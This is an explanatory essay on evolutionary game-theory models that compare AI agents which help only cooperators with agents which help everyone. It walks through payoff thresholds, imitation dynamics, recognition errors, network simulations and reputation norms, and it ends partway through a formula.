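# AI agents that help only cooperators: can they sustain cooperation among people?

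## The question, the games and how behaviour spreads

In research on the evolution of cooperation, a discriminatory AI is an agent that helps people who help others and withholds help from people who do not, while a Samaritan AI helps everyone. For example, an AI agent might answer questions alongside the human members of a programmers' forum. A stranger asks it for help with a bug, and the forum's log shows that he has asked other members forty questions and answered none. A Samaritan agent would help him anyway, which sets a good example but gives him no particular reason to follow it. A discriminatory agent would decline until he had answered a few questions himself. That gives him a reason to help others, but he may leave instead, or the log may have missed answers he gave elsewhere.

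The forum depends on its members continuing to answer each other, and any single request matters little to it. More generally, in hybrid populations, where humans and AI agents interact, do agents that help only cooperators keep people cooperating, and do they manage it better than agents that help everybody?

Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) turned this question into a mathematical model at a workshop in June 2023 and described it in the preprint *Discriminatory or Samaritan*. Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues (2024) published the peer-reviewed version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma*. The preprint's abstract refers to a "human population", which the later abstract changes to "human-like agents". The later term is better because the "humans" in these models are simple imitators. Their behaviour is evidence about real people only so far as real people behave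 like them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the donation game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward. If both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one cooperates, the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's payoff", and the defector receives T, the temptation. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S.

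Most of the models use a simpler special case, the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c, and the other player gains a benefit b that is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 5 and c = 1, your own payoff is:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 4 (R) | −1 (S) |
| **You defect** | 5 (T) | 0 (P) |

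In either column, defecting earns you 1 more, the cost you saved. Someone who meets a stranger once and cares only about her own payoff will therefore defect, whatever she expects the stranger to do. Two people who both reason this way get 0 each, when they could have had 4 each. Game theorists call defection the dominant strategy, and *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) attributes the dilemma to the gap between that strategy and the outcome everyone would prefer.

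The argument assumes that two people meet only once. If they meet repeatedly, someone who defects today may lose the other's help tomorrow, so cooperating may be in their own interest. Booker and colleagues make every meeting one-shot, so any cooperation among their simulated people must have another cause.

### Evolution as imitation

Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread when successful ones multiply. In biology this happens through offspring, but in the models here it happens because people copy each other, so a "generation" is a round of copying.

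The rule works as follows. Pick a person at random, and pick a role model for her at random. She compares her own average payoff with the role model's and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the difference is the role model's payoff minus hers. The formula is the Fermi function, borrowed from statistical physics. The parameter β is the intensity of selection, meaning how strongly payoff differences decide whom people imitate. At β = 0 she copies half the time, no matter what anyone earns. For a difference of one point the rule gives:

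| β | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 more | Chance of copying someone who earns 1 less |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

At β = 0.1, people decide whether to copy someone almost at random. At β = 5, they almost never copy anyone poorer than themselves. Booker and colleagues describe low β as a "slow-moving" society and high β as a fast one. This is a little misleading, since β governs how much payoffs weigh in the decision, and people at β = 0.1 change their behaviour often. The meaning of a β value also depends on the unit of payoff. Counting the same earnings in pence instead of pounds, with β unchanged, makes people a hundred times more sensitive to them.

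Some evidence on how people imitate comes from a 2010 laboratory experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma, cited by Masuda (2012) in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*. Subjects departed from copying the best earner about 30% of the time. Masuda takes this as a sign that selection among people is fairly weak, but adds that the experiment also counts against the extremely weak selection that theorists often assume for mathematical convenience. That leaves a wide range of plausible selection strengths between the two extremes, and where people fall within it matters a good deal.

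### Taking over, and the long run

Suppose six people play the donation game above, each against all the others, and only one cooperates. She meets only defectors, so she averages −1 point per game. Each defector meets her in one of five games and averages 1. The gap is 2 points, and it stays the same however many of the six cooperate.

At each step, the number of cooperators rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, until everyone does the same thing. The fixation probability is the chance that everyone ends up with the single newcomer's strategy. With β = 0 it is one in six, because each of the six starting players is equally likely to be the one whose behaviour survives. With β = 0.1 it is 9.5% for a lone cooperator and 25.9% for a lone defector among five cooperators, so defection has a clear advantage even in this small group of people who barely respond to payoffs. With β = 1 the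 cooperator's chance falls to about one in 25,000 and the defector's rises to 86%.

The stationary distribution describes the long run. Assume that people occasionally try the other strategy at random, rarely enough that each trial dies out or takes over before the next begins. The group then switches between "all cooperate" and "all defect", and the stationary distribution is the share of time it spends in each. With two strategies, the share for cooperation is its fixation probability divided by the sum of the two fixation probabilities. At β = 0.1 that is 9.5 / (9.5 + 25.9), or 27% of the time. At β = 1 it is less than 0.005%. When a modelling paper gives a "frequency of cooperation" of 27%, it may well mean that the population spends about a quarter of its time with everyone cooperating, and hardly any time with a quarter of its people cooperating.

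### Two routes by which an AI agent can change people

The population now also includes AI agents whose behaviour never changes. With N humans and M agents, the AI share of the population, α, is M/(N + M). The agents can affect the humans by being copied or by changing the payoff from cooperation.

Samaritans spread cooperation by being copied. If two Samaritans join six people who all defect, one in four members of the group cooperates, so a person choosing someone to copy has a one-in-four chance of picking a cooperator. But the Samaritans average about −0.3, while the defectors who exploit them average 1.4, so she may not copy the cooperator she picks. She does so 46% of the time at β = 0.1, 15% at β = 1 and about one time in 5,000 at β = 5. Payoffs also give people no reason to cooperate with a Samaritan, since defecting against one earns 5 and cooperating earns 4.

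A cooperator gets 4 from each discriminatory agent, and a defector gets 0. With two of these agents among the six people, a lone human cooperator averages 0.43 and the defectors 0.71, so defecting still earns slightly more. With a third agent, the cooperator averages 0.88 and the defectors 0.63, so cooperating earns more. High β strengthens this effect, because people who attend closely to payoffs respond to the reversal. But if all six people defect, they keep defecting until one of them tries cooperation for some other reason. Booker and colleagues assume that a discriminatory agent always mirrors the person it meets, so a defector meeting one sees only defection and has no cooperation to copy.

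That last assumption may not hold, because members of a forum like the one above can watch the agent help a third person and might copy its behaviour. The model excludes this, so it probably understates the influence of a selective agent's example. In these models, which design produces more cooperation overall depends mainly on β, because a higher β weakens one route and strengthens the other.

### Where the idea came from

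Both designs have older relatives. Samaritan AI descends from the "zealot", a member of a population who never changes behaviour. Zealots first appeared in models of voting, where physicists showed that a few committed voters can draw a population with no strong preference to their side. Masuda carried them over to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in a version where mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays T and everything else pays 0. He found that all ordinary players end up cooperating when

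T ≤ 1 + y/w,

where y is the number of zealots per ordinary player and w, between 0 and 1, is his measure of selection intensity. Take one zealot for every twenty ordinary players. At w = 0.1, full cooperation survives a temptation of up to 1.5; at w = 1, only up to 1.05. His zealots work by being copied, and like Samaritans they work best on people who pay little attention to payoffs. Above the limit some cooperation remains. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) has a similar result for the Fermi rule, under which zealots always induce at least some cooperation among ordinary players.

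Masuda's population was infinite. Nakajima and Masuda (2013) studied finite populations in *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* and found that a single zealous cooperator guarantees that everyone will eventually cooperate, because the population can stay at universal cooperation but no longer at universal defection. But reaching universal cooperation can take a very long time. Below Masuda's limit on T, the expected time grows roughly as N ln N, where N is the number of ordinary players. Above that limit, it grows exponentially with N, so a large population would, in practice, never get there.

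Strictly, a population that includes Samaritans cannot settle into universal defection. Booker and colleagues compute long-run cooperation from fixation probabilities for Samaritans too, as if it could. Their Samaritan figures are therefore approximations, and they overstate defection if the time allowed is long enough.

Discriminatory AI closely resembles an earlier idea, the "cooperation facilitator". Mobilia (2012), in *Stochastic dynamics of the prisoner's dilemma with cooperation facilitators*, studied a population containing a fixed number of individuals who cooperate with cooperators and leave defectors' payoffs unchanged. In a very large population, cooperation prevails once the facilitators' share exceeds c/b, the cost of helping divided by its benefit. In a finite population, chance also affects the outcome, but the threshold still matters. Mobilia's main example has 200 individuals,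 with b = 1 and c = 0.1, so the threshold is 10%. With 24 facilitators (12%), a lone cooperator has a 1.7% chance of taking over according to his formula, about three times the chance if payoffs had no effect. With 16 facilitators (8%), the chance is 0.03%, about a twentieth of that neutral figure.

Mobilia did not ask how a facilitator knows whom to help. One answer is intention recognition, which means inferring what someone intends from what they have done. In *The Role of Intention Recognition in the Evolution of Cooperative Behavior*, Han, Pereira and Santos claimed in 2011 to be the first to examine its part in the evolution of cooperation. *Intention Recognition Promotes The Emergence of Cooperation*, by the same three researchers, sets out a detailed mechanism. Players meet repeatedly and remember a fixed number of past rounds. A recogniser calculates its co-player's cooperative moves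 minus defections, then does the same for its own moves towards that co-player. It multiplies its own balance by an optimism factor between 0 and 1, adds the two figures, and cooperates if the total is zero or more.

Say the recogniser has cooperated in all five remembered rounds and the co-player in two of them. The co-player's balance is −1 and the recogniser's is 5. With an optimism factor of 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the recogniser forgives. With a factor of 0.1, the total is −0.5 and it defects. The recogniser's own balance counts because someone you have treated well has grounds to trust you, and is therefore more likely to mean well. Han and colleagues report that recognisers outlasted the best-known strategies for repeated play, including tit-for-tat, even when players sometimes made a wrong move by accident.

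Those recognisers were ordinary members of the population and could be copied or die out. Booker and colleagues' discriminatory agents also rely on recognition, but they are permanent, play only once, and never misjudge the person they are playing.

### What these models leave out

The first limitation Booker and colleagues list is their assumption that agents recognise cooperators perfectly. It is also the hardest to justify, because a one-shot game provides no history from which to infer who cooperates. The agents must rely on outside information, such as a person's reputation, which can be wrong.

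The model gives people too few options, because they can only cooperate with everyone or defect against everyone. A real person could cooperate with a discriminatory agent to get its help and still exploit other people. This does better than cooperating with everyone if she can tell agents from humans and the agent judges her only by how she treats it. García and Traulsen show that leaving out strategies can change a model's results. In one model of group cooperation with punishment, cooperation stays high with four hand-picked strategies but collapses when everyone can punish and be punished, which makes 24 strategies. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity and using the dynamics to find out which ones matter. The results for Samaritan and discriminatory AI might not hold if this were done.

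The imitation rule needs a payoff for the role model, even when the role model is an AI agent. Booker and colleagues give a Samaritan the payoff a human cooperator would get. It is hard to say what this payoff corresponds to in software, or why a person would envy it. Booker and colleagues do allow a separate β when the role model is an AI agent, which allows for the possibility that people don't treat machines as peers.

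In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) defend simple fixed agents as a source of intuition but concede that these agents are far from current autonomous systems. They also point out that models usually treat artificial agents as independent, although many may belong to one company and act together. Humans tend to cooperate less with machines than with other humans, and *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* starts from this pattern. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 participants in Japan with about 600 in the United States, in one-shot games that included the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents, so a model with one kind of imitator cannot represent both groups.

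## Helping everyone or only cooperators in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Booker and colleagues put N people and M AI agents in a well-mixed population, meaning that everybody plays everybody else. The agents in a group are all Samaritan, all discriminatory or all "Malicious AI", the preprint's term for agents that always defect. Booker and colleagues compute how often the people cooperate for different values of the number of agents, the benefit b and the intensity of selection β.

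In the donation game, Booker and colleagues' formulas become simple enough to check by hand. The figures below for groups of a particular size are calculated from those formulas and do not appear in their paper.

### When discriminatory agents make cooperation pay

Suppose k of the N people cooperate. Each of them receives b from the other k − 1 cooperators and pays c to the other N − 1 people. She also earns b − c from each of the M discriminatory agents, because they recognise her and cooperate. A defector receives b from all k cooperators, pays nothing and gets nothing from the agents. Subtracting the defector's total from the cooperator's leaves

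(M − 1)(b − c) − Nc.

So cooperators earn more than defectors when (M − 1)(b − c) exceeds Nc. The number of cooperators, k, cancels out, so whether cooperating earns more doesn't depend on how many people already cooperate.

In a large population the "− 1" stops mattering, and the condition becomes

α > c/b.

Somebody who always cooperates loses c in every meeting, but gains the agents' help, worth b, in the fraction α of her meetings that are with agents. Other people's behaviour doesn't affect whether she does better by cooperating or defecting, because human cooperators help her either way and human defectors never do. Cooperating is therefore better only if αb is greater than c, which means agents must make up more than c/b of the population. This threshold is a fifth when b = 5 and c = 1, and half when b is only twice c. Mobilia's facilitators, which also reward only cooperators, have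 the same threshold.

On the programmers' forum, an answer might take ten minutes to write and save the asker two hours. Then b is twelve times c, and agents would need to make up one twelfth of the population. In the model, every agent meets every person equally often, so the agents' share of the population is also their share of people's meetings. A single forum agent, though, could answer a third of all questions. On the forum, the threshold should therefore apply to the share of a person's dealings that are with agents, and one busy agent may be enough.

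The table shows a group of 100 people with b = 5 and c = 1.

| Discriminatory agents | AI share | Cooperator's advantage per game | Cooperation at β = 0.1 | Cooperation at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.7% | −0.20 | 12% | nearly 0% |
| 25 | 20.0% | −0.03 | 42% | 4% |
| 26 | 20.6% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 27 | 21.3% | +0.03 | 58% | 96% |
| 40 | 28.6% | +0.40 | 98% | nearly 100% |

At β = 1, increasing the number of agents from 25 to 27 raises cooperation from 4% to 96%, although with 27 agents cooperators earn only 4 points more than defectors over 126 games. This advantage hardly affects a single decision, since a defector who compares herself with a cooperator copies him 50.8% of the time. But the group moves from universal defection to universal cooperation only through many such decisions, so the small bias adds up. A lone cooperator among 99 defectors has a 3.3% chance of taking over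 the group, while a lone defector among 99 cooperators has a 0.14% chance. Dividing the first chance by the sum of the two gives the 96% cooperation level. At β = 0.1, the chances are 1.17% and 0.85%, which gives 58%.

A real group would probably switch less abruptly. Everyone in the model has the same costs and benefits, so they all cross the threshold together. On a forum, experts who can answer in a minute would find cooperation worthwhile with fewer agents than beginners would need, so cooperation would rise gradually with the number of agents.

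The donation game is also a special case, because defecting saves c whatever the other player does. In other Prisoner's Dilemmas, the gain from defecting against a cooperator (T − R) can differ from the gain from defecting against a defector (P − S). With the common textbook payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, these gains are 2 and 1. If discriminatory agents make up 40% of a large population, cooperators earn more than defectors when cooperators are rare, but less when they are common. The population therefore settles with a third of its people cooperating. Full cooperation requires at least half the population to be AI agents.

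With T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, the gain from defecting is 1 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, and the same 40% AI share produces a tipping point. Cooperation spreads if more than two thirds of people already cooperate, and otherwise dies out. Booker and colleagues note that an intermediate equilibrium can exist but do not pursue it. This matters when applying c/b outside the donation game, because the same AI share could sustain cooperation in one setting and fail in another.

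### What mistakes do to the threshold

The agents so far have never misjudged anyone. The preprint promises an appendix on imperfect recognition, but its two appendices deal with other things. The condition is easy to derive, though. Suppose an agent mistakes a fraction ε of cooperators for defectors and the same fraction of defectors for cooperators. A cooperator gets its help with probability 1 − ε and a defector with probability ε. Cooperating now raises a person's chance of help by 1 − 2ε, where it used to raise it from zero to certainty. In a large population, cooperators earn more when

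α(1 − 2ε)b > c.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the AI share needed rises from 20% to 22% at an error rate of 5%, to 25% at 10%, and to 50% at 30%. At an error rate of 40%, no share is enough. Assuming perfect recognition is therefore fairly harmless if the classifier is good, but it invalidates the result if the classifier is poor, at least where the agents are numerous.

Near the threshold, even a small error rate can eliminate the cooperators' advantage. In the group of 100 people with 27 agents, a rate of 1.5% is enough. At 5%, cooperation at β = 1 falls from 96% to 0.06%, and restoring the advantage takes 30 agents. A designer who chose the number of agents using the formula that assumes no errors would choose too few.

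Refusing a cooperator and helping a defector weaken the incentive to cooperate equally, since each reduces the benefit of cooperating in that meeting by b. The two error rates therefore affect the incentive only through their sum. An agent that helps every cooperator and 20% of defectors gives the same incentive as one that refuses 10% of cooperators and helps 10% of defectors. The two agents affect people very differently, though, because only the second refuses people who have done nothing wrong, and it does further harm if its errors fall mostly on one group.

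This calculation still assumes that people never copy a discriminatory agent. The formula may be slightly too pessimistic, because an agent that helps defectors by mistake occasionally sets an example that people could copy. How an agent could know that a stranger cooperates is a separate problem.

### How Samaritans keep cooperation going

A human cooperator earns b − c from a Samaritan and a human defector earns b. Adding more Samaritans never closes that gap. Across the whole group, a cooperator earns less than a defector by

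c + b/(N + M − 1)

per game, or simply by c when the population is large.

Malicious agents, which always defect, leave the same payoff gap between defectors and cooperators as Samaritans do. They give nothing to anybody, and a cooperator loses c by cooperating with each of them. In this game, the two kinds of agent therefore differ only in the example they set. At β = 0, when payoffs have no influence, Samaritans eventually bring everyone to cooperate and malicious agents bring everyone to defect. Discriminatory agents leave the outcome at fifty-fifty, because people neither copy them nor respond to the rewards they give.

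How far the example carries is a matter of two flows. Let x be the share of people who cooperate in a large population. A defector can switch by copying either a human cooperator or a Samaritan. A cooperator can switch only by copying a human defector. Because cooperators earn c less, a cooperator who has picked a defector to compare herself with is exp(βc) times as likely to copy him as he would be to copy her. The two flows balance when

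(1 − α)x + α = (1 − α)x × exp(βc).

The left side is the supply of cooperators to copy. The right side is the supply of people who might leave cooperation, weighted by their greater readiness to switch. Solving for x gives

x = α / ((1 − α)(exp(βc) − 1)).

If the right-hand side comes to 1 or more, everybody ends up cooperating. That happens when α is at least 1 − exp(−βc).

The result is easier to read as a headcount. Since α/(1 − α) is just M/N, the number of human cooperators settles at M/(exp(βc) − 1), so each Samaritan keeps a fixed number of people cooperating until there are no defectors left to convert. With c = 1:

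| β | Human cooperators per Samaritan | AI share needed for full cooperation | Cooperation with 27 Samaritans per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 63% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 99% | 0.2% |

At β = 0.1, Samaritans are an efficient way to keep people cooperating. At β = 1, it takes almost two Samaritans to keep one person cooperating. At β = 5, it takes about 150, so nearly all of the cooperation comes from the agents themselves.

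These formulas do not contain the benefit b. A Samaritan's influence depends on what people save by defecting, so making help more valuable does not strengthen it. In the preprint, Booker and colleagues' expression for the payoff difference reduces to −c in the donation game, whatever b is. A higher benefit therefore cannot lead everyone to cooperate in a large population, although they write, in discussing the large-population equation, that a high enough benefit does so even at high β. In a small population, a higher benefit slightly hurts cooperation because of the extra b/(N + M − 1) term.

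The preprint also gives the wrong threshold for the case where people weigh an AI agent's payoff the same as a person's. Its general formula, which allows the two weights to differ, is correct, and in the donation game it reduces to 1 − exp(−βc) when they are equal. The preprint's simplified version instead comes to 1/(1 + exp(βc)). This would require an AI share of 47.5% at β = 0.1, where the correct figure is 9.5%, and 27% at β = 1, where the correct figure is 63%. The printed threshold falls as β rises, which would mean that Samaritans work better on people who pay close attention to payoffs. That contradicts the preprint's own numerical results, so the error seems to be confined to this one line of algebra.

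### Zero, 16 or 100 per cent

For small groups, Booker and colleagues calculate long-run cooperation from the two fixation probabilities instead. With Samaritans in the donation game, the odds of cooperation against defection are

(N + M − 1)! / ((N − 1)! M!) × exp(−β(N − 1)(c + b/(N + M − 1))).

The factorials measure the agents' example and the exponential measures the temptation to defect. With 100 people, 27 Samaritans, b = 5 and c = 1, the example contributes a factor of about exp(63) and the temptation a factor of exp(−103β). At β = 0.1 the example wins easily and cooperation is nearly 100%. At β = 1 the odds are about exp(−40), and cooperation is nearly 0%. This is how the two methods compare for both designs, with 27 agents for every 100 people:

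| Design and method | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory, formula for 100 people | 58% | 96% |
| Discriminatory, large population | 100% | 100% |
| Samaritan, formula for 100 people | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |
| Samaritan, large population | 100% | 16% |

The difference between 0% and 16% comes from the fixation method's assumption that a group with Samaritans can settle into universal defection, and has very little to do with group size. In fact, someone occasionally copies a Samaritan while other people return to defection, so the number of cooperators stays near the level where these changes balance. Redoing the calculation for exactly 100 people, while letting them leave universal defection by copying a Samaritan, gives about 15 cooperators on average, very close to the large-population figure.

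The useful figure is 16%, but there is also a third answer, 100%, because Nakajima and Masuda showed that a group with even one Samaritan will eventually cooperate in full. For these 100 people at β = 1, however, going from about 15 cooperators to 100 by chance would take more than 10^23 copying steps, which is longer than any population has.

The same flaw does no harm to the discriminatory results, because nobody copies a discriminatory agent in this model.

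### Which design does better

Zimmaro and colleagues conclude that Samaritans can promote more cooperation than discriminatory agents when selection is weak, and that discriminatory agents do better only when selection is strong. In their abstract, they describe a slow-moving society as one where change based on payoff differences is moderate. This is closer to what β measures than the preprint's wording is.

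In the example of 100 people and 27 agents, Samaritans do better at β = 0.1, by nearly 100% to 58%. At β = 1, discriminatory agents do better, by 96% to 16%, or by 96% to nearly 0% on the preprint's formula. The formula puts the crossover at about β = 0.6, but the balance of flows used for the Samaritans puts it at about 0.3. The preprint's method therefore makes Samaritans look useful over a wider range of β than they are.

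At very low β, it also takes far fewer Samaritans than discriminatory agents to make cooperation common. With three agents among 100 people at β = 0.1, the preprint's formula gives 84% cooperation if the agents are Samaritans and about 0.01% if they are discriminatory.

However, part of the reversal depends on the group being small. When the group is ten times larger, with 1,000 people and 270 agents, and β stays at 0.1 and the AI share at 21.3%, cooperation with discriminatory agents rises from 58% to 99.7%. These agents did poorly in the smaller group because chance outweighed a small payoff advantage, and chance matters less as numbers grow. The Samaritans' remaining lead is negligible.

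In a large population, which agents do better depends on whether the AI share is above or below c/b, not only on the intensity of selection, β. If the share is below c/b, discriminatory agents fail at every β, while Samaritans keep some people cooperating, perhaps everyone at low β and hardly anyone at high β. If the share is above c/b, discriminatory agents bring everyone to cooperate, provided that a few people cooperate to begin with. Samaritans, whose effect still depends on β, can at best match them.

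How much help people get also matters, and the number of cooperators doesn't fully measure it. With 20 discriminatory agents per 100 people, just below the threshold, and β = 1, practically everyone defects, the agents refuse to help them, and people earn about 0 points per game. With the same number of Samaritans, only 12% of people cooperate, but people earn about 1.2 points per game on average, mostly from the agents' help. With 27 agents per 100 people, the discriminatory design does better. People earn about 4 points per game once everyone cooperates, compared with 1.5 with Samaritans. An operator who is unsure of being above the threshold therefore takes a real risk by choosing discriminatory agents, because falling slightly short leaves people with almost no help from each other or from the agents.

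Each time a Samaritan helps, somebody bears the cost c, and in the case with 16% cooperation, 84% of the people it helps are defectors. The preprint does not count this cost. Booker and colleagues compare discriminatory AI to a third party that punishes wrongdoers, with the advantage that the AI "does not bear the cost of punishment". This is trivially true in the donation game, because the agent only withholds help, which saves it c. But running a system that tracks everyone's behaviour to find out who cooperates would have a cost, which the preprint also leaves out.

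A designer would also need a rough estimate of β, the intensity of selection, and it is not obvious what to measure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report that cites this work, suggests that in populations of AI agents β could be how fast agents learn from successful peers, how fast users adopt or discard agents, or how fast developers produce and replace them. These speeds could differ widely within one system. Users might drop a disappointing assistant within a day, while its developer takes months to release a new one. Discriminatory agents would look better if β were based on the users' speed, and Samaritans perhaps would if it were based on the developer's.

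Booker and colleagues suggest tailoring the agent to the person. It might act more like a Samaritan with people who respond well to cooperation and be more selective with people who cooperate less. But this is close to what a discriminatory agent already does, so it is unclear how much tailoring would add.

Mixing the two designs in one group looks more promising, but the model covers only one design at a time. Suppose one Samaritan joins the 27 discriminatory agents among 100 people. Cooperators still earn slightly more than defectors (0.02 points per game). Universal defection can no longer last, because people can copy the Samaritan and become the first cooperators, which cannot happen with discriminatory agents alone. The discriminatory agents then make it worthwhile for these people to keep cooperating.

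### People who can tell that a role model is an AI

The results so far assume that people judge an AI agent's success exactly as they judge a person's. Zimmaro and colleagues find that when people in the model can tell AI agents from other people, they cooperate more if they ignore how well the AI agents perform.

The preprint's equation, which has a separate intensity of selection for comparisons with AI agents, shows why. When that intensity is zero, a person who picks an AI agent as her role model copies it half the time, regardless of its earnings. A Samaritan always earns less than the defectors around it, so people are less likely to copy it if they consider its earnings. When the intensity between people is 1, disregarding the AI's earnings lowers the AI share needed for full cooperation from 63% to 48%. With 27 Samaritans per 100 people, it raises cooperation from 16% to 29% at that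 intensity, and from 0.2% to 14% at an intensity of 5.

Conversely, if people compare themselves with an AI more strictly than with each other (an intensity of 3 against 1), cooperation falls below 3%. These differences in intensity don't affect the results for discriminatory agents, because nobody copies them.

This finding depends on how often people copy the Samaritans, a rate that the model assumes and that only observation of real people could supply. The people in the model ignore what a Samaritan earns but still take it as an example as readily as they would take a person. Someone who thinks a program has no earnings worth comparing may well also think its behaviour has no bearing on her own. If people in the case with 29% cooperation considered an AI as a role model only a tenth as often, cooperation would fall to about 3%.

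### Lattices and scale-free networks

People usually deal with some members of a population more often than others, so Booker and colleagues also simulate two networks. The first is a 50 × 50 square lattice, where each member plays only its four immediate neighbours. The second is a scale-free network of 1,000 members, who have four connections on average. A few hubs have very many connections, because new members added as the network is built are more likely to link to members who are already well connected.

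In both networks, b = 2, c = 1, the AI share ranges from 0 to 0.4, and β is 0.1, 1 or 5. The program places the AI agents at random and starts the remaining members as cooperators or defectors with equal probability. Each run lasts 100,000 steps, and one member has a chance to copy a neighbour at each step. Each member of the lattice therefore gets about 40 chances, which may not be enough for slow changes to finish.

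On the lattice, Samaritans produce high cooperation at low β, and cooperation rises with their share of the population. Booker and colleagues call their scale-free results preliminary. These resemble the lattice results at low β, but at high β Samaritans "only slightly prevent complete defection". This agrees with the well-mixed equation, which at β = 5 gives less than 0.5% cooperation even when Samaritans are 40% of the population. The preprint's discussion repeats an earlier claim that committed cooperators help only in well-mixed populations, but its own lattice results count against it.

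According to its abstract, the preprint compares the two designs in "both well-mixed and structured populations", but for both networks the text reports results only for Samaritan AI. The chosen payoffs would also have put discriminatory agents at a disadvantage. With b = 2 and c = 1, the well-mixed threshold c/b is 50%, but the simulations only go up to 40% agents. A fair comparison would need a larger benefit or more agents.

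The values of β are not directly comparable either. In the well-mixed model people compare average payoffs per game, while on the networks they compare totals. A cooperator on the lattice loses c in each of four games, so β = 0.1 there is roughly as strong as β = 0.4 in the well-mixed model. The difference is greater on the scale-free network, because a hub adds up payoffs from dozens of games and may look very successful or unsuccessful whatever it does.

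Booker and colleagues consider the similar results consistent with the network's shape having no influence on the final state. They add that placing agents at hubs could change the results drastically, but they have not tested this. An AI agent that answers questions in every thread of a forum would occupy such a hub, so the random placement in these simulations leaves out the most likely position for a real agent.

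## Artificial agents that act on reputations

A discriminatory agent could use reputations to decide which strangers to help. Indirect reciprocity means helping people according to how they have treated others. One person, the donor, either gives up c so that another, the recipient, gains b, or refuses. An observer then judges whether the donor is good or bad, and this judgment spreads through gossip or a public rating. When the donor later needs help herself, her next partner helps her if her reputation is good. So by helping a stranger, she loses c now but can gain b later from somebody else. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites more than a dozen experiments in which people helped those who had helped others.

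The observer needs a rule for reaching a verdict, and this rule is the social norm. A first-order norm looks only at what the donor did. A second-order norm also looks at the recipient's reputation, which, as Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, point out, lets observers separate justified from unjustified defection. Most of the work on AI agents uses these four norms, which differ only in how they treat someone who meets a bad recipient:

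| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

### Why refusing a defector can cost a good name

Suppose Tom has asked forty questions on the programmers' forum and answered none, so everyone there considers him bad. He asks Ana for help and she declines. Under image scoring, only her refusal counts, so she becomes bad too. Under shunning, she becomes bad whether or not she helps him. Under simple standing and stern judging, her refusal is justified and she stays good. If she had helped Tom, she would have stayed good under simple standing but become bad under stern judging.

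On a forum that uses image scoring, a discriminatory agent would therefore lose its own good name every time it turned a free-rider away.

The norm also determines whether people have a reason to discriminate. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) gives two conditions for a population of discriminators to be stable. In its basic model a reputation lasts, on average, for one turn as a recipient, so a good name is worth b. Helping a good recipient must improve the donor's chance of a good name by enough to outweigh c, and helping a bad recipient must not. All four norms meet the first condition, but image scoring fails the second. With b = 5 and c = 1, Ana gives up 1 by helping Tom, who has a bad name, but keeps a good name worth 5, so she does better to help him. If everybody reasons this way, they help everyone, and free-riders have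 the advantage again.

Shunning meets both conditions but has another weakness, because it spreads bad reputations. Anyone who meets a recipient with a bad reputation gets one herself, whatever she does, and so does the next person who meets her.

### Five agents in a hundred

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, added AI agents to a model of this kind. The population has 100 members, who all agree on each member's reputation. The simulated people can help everyone, help nobody, or help only those with a good reputation. They copy each other's strategies by the Fermi rule and occasionally switch at random. The AI agents follow one of the same three strategies and never change. In Booker and colleagues' model, only the AI could discriminate in whom it helped.

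Three kinds of error each occur at a rate of 1%: a donor does the opposite of what she intended, an observer assigns the wrong reputation, or a donor misremembers the recipient's reputation. If everybody discriminates, these errors leave about 97% of a large population with a good reputation under simple standing and 96% under stern judging, but only 50% under image scoring and 21% under shunning, according to Pires and Santos's equations.

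With b = 2c and no agents, defection prevails under every norm. When discriminatory agents make up about 5% of the population, cooperation becomes almost universal under simple standing and stern judging. With b = 1.1c, where helping is barely worthwhile, reaching that level takes about 15%. (The paper prints these figures as 0.05% and 0.15%, but its graphs show fractions of the population, so 0.05 means 5%.) Agents also increase cooperation under image scoring, but beyond a certain point adding more slightly reduces it. Under shunning, they increase cooperation only a little.

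Five per cent is strikingly low, since the threshold c/b from the one-shot model would be 50% here. The threshold has not gone away, though. Let x be the share of discriminators in a large population, counting people and agents together, with everyone else defecting. Without errors, and under either simple standing or stern judging, a discriminator earns more than a defector by

(xb − c) / (2 − x).

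This is positive when x exceeds c/b, so discriminators must still make up half of the population before discriminating is advantageous, but most of them can now be human.

The agents help people to reach that point mainly by being copied. A defector can pick an agent as her role model and start to discriminate, whereas agents never switch back. Discrimination keeps spreading, even while it earns less than defection, if the agents' share of the population is greater than

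x(1 − exp(−β(c − bx)/(2 − x)))

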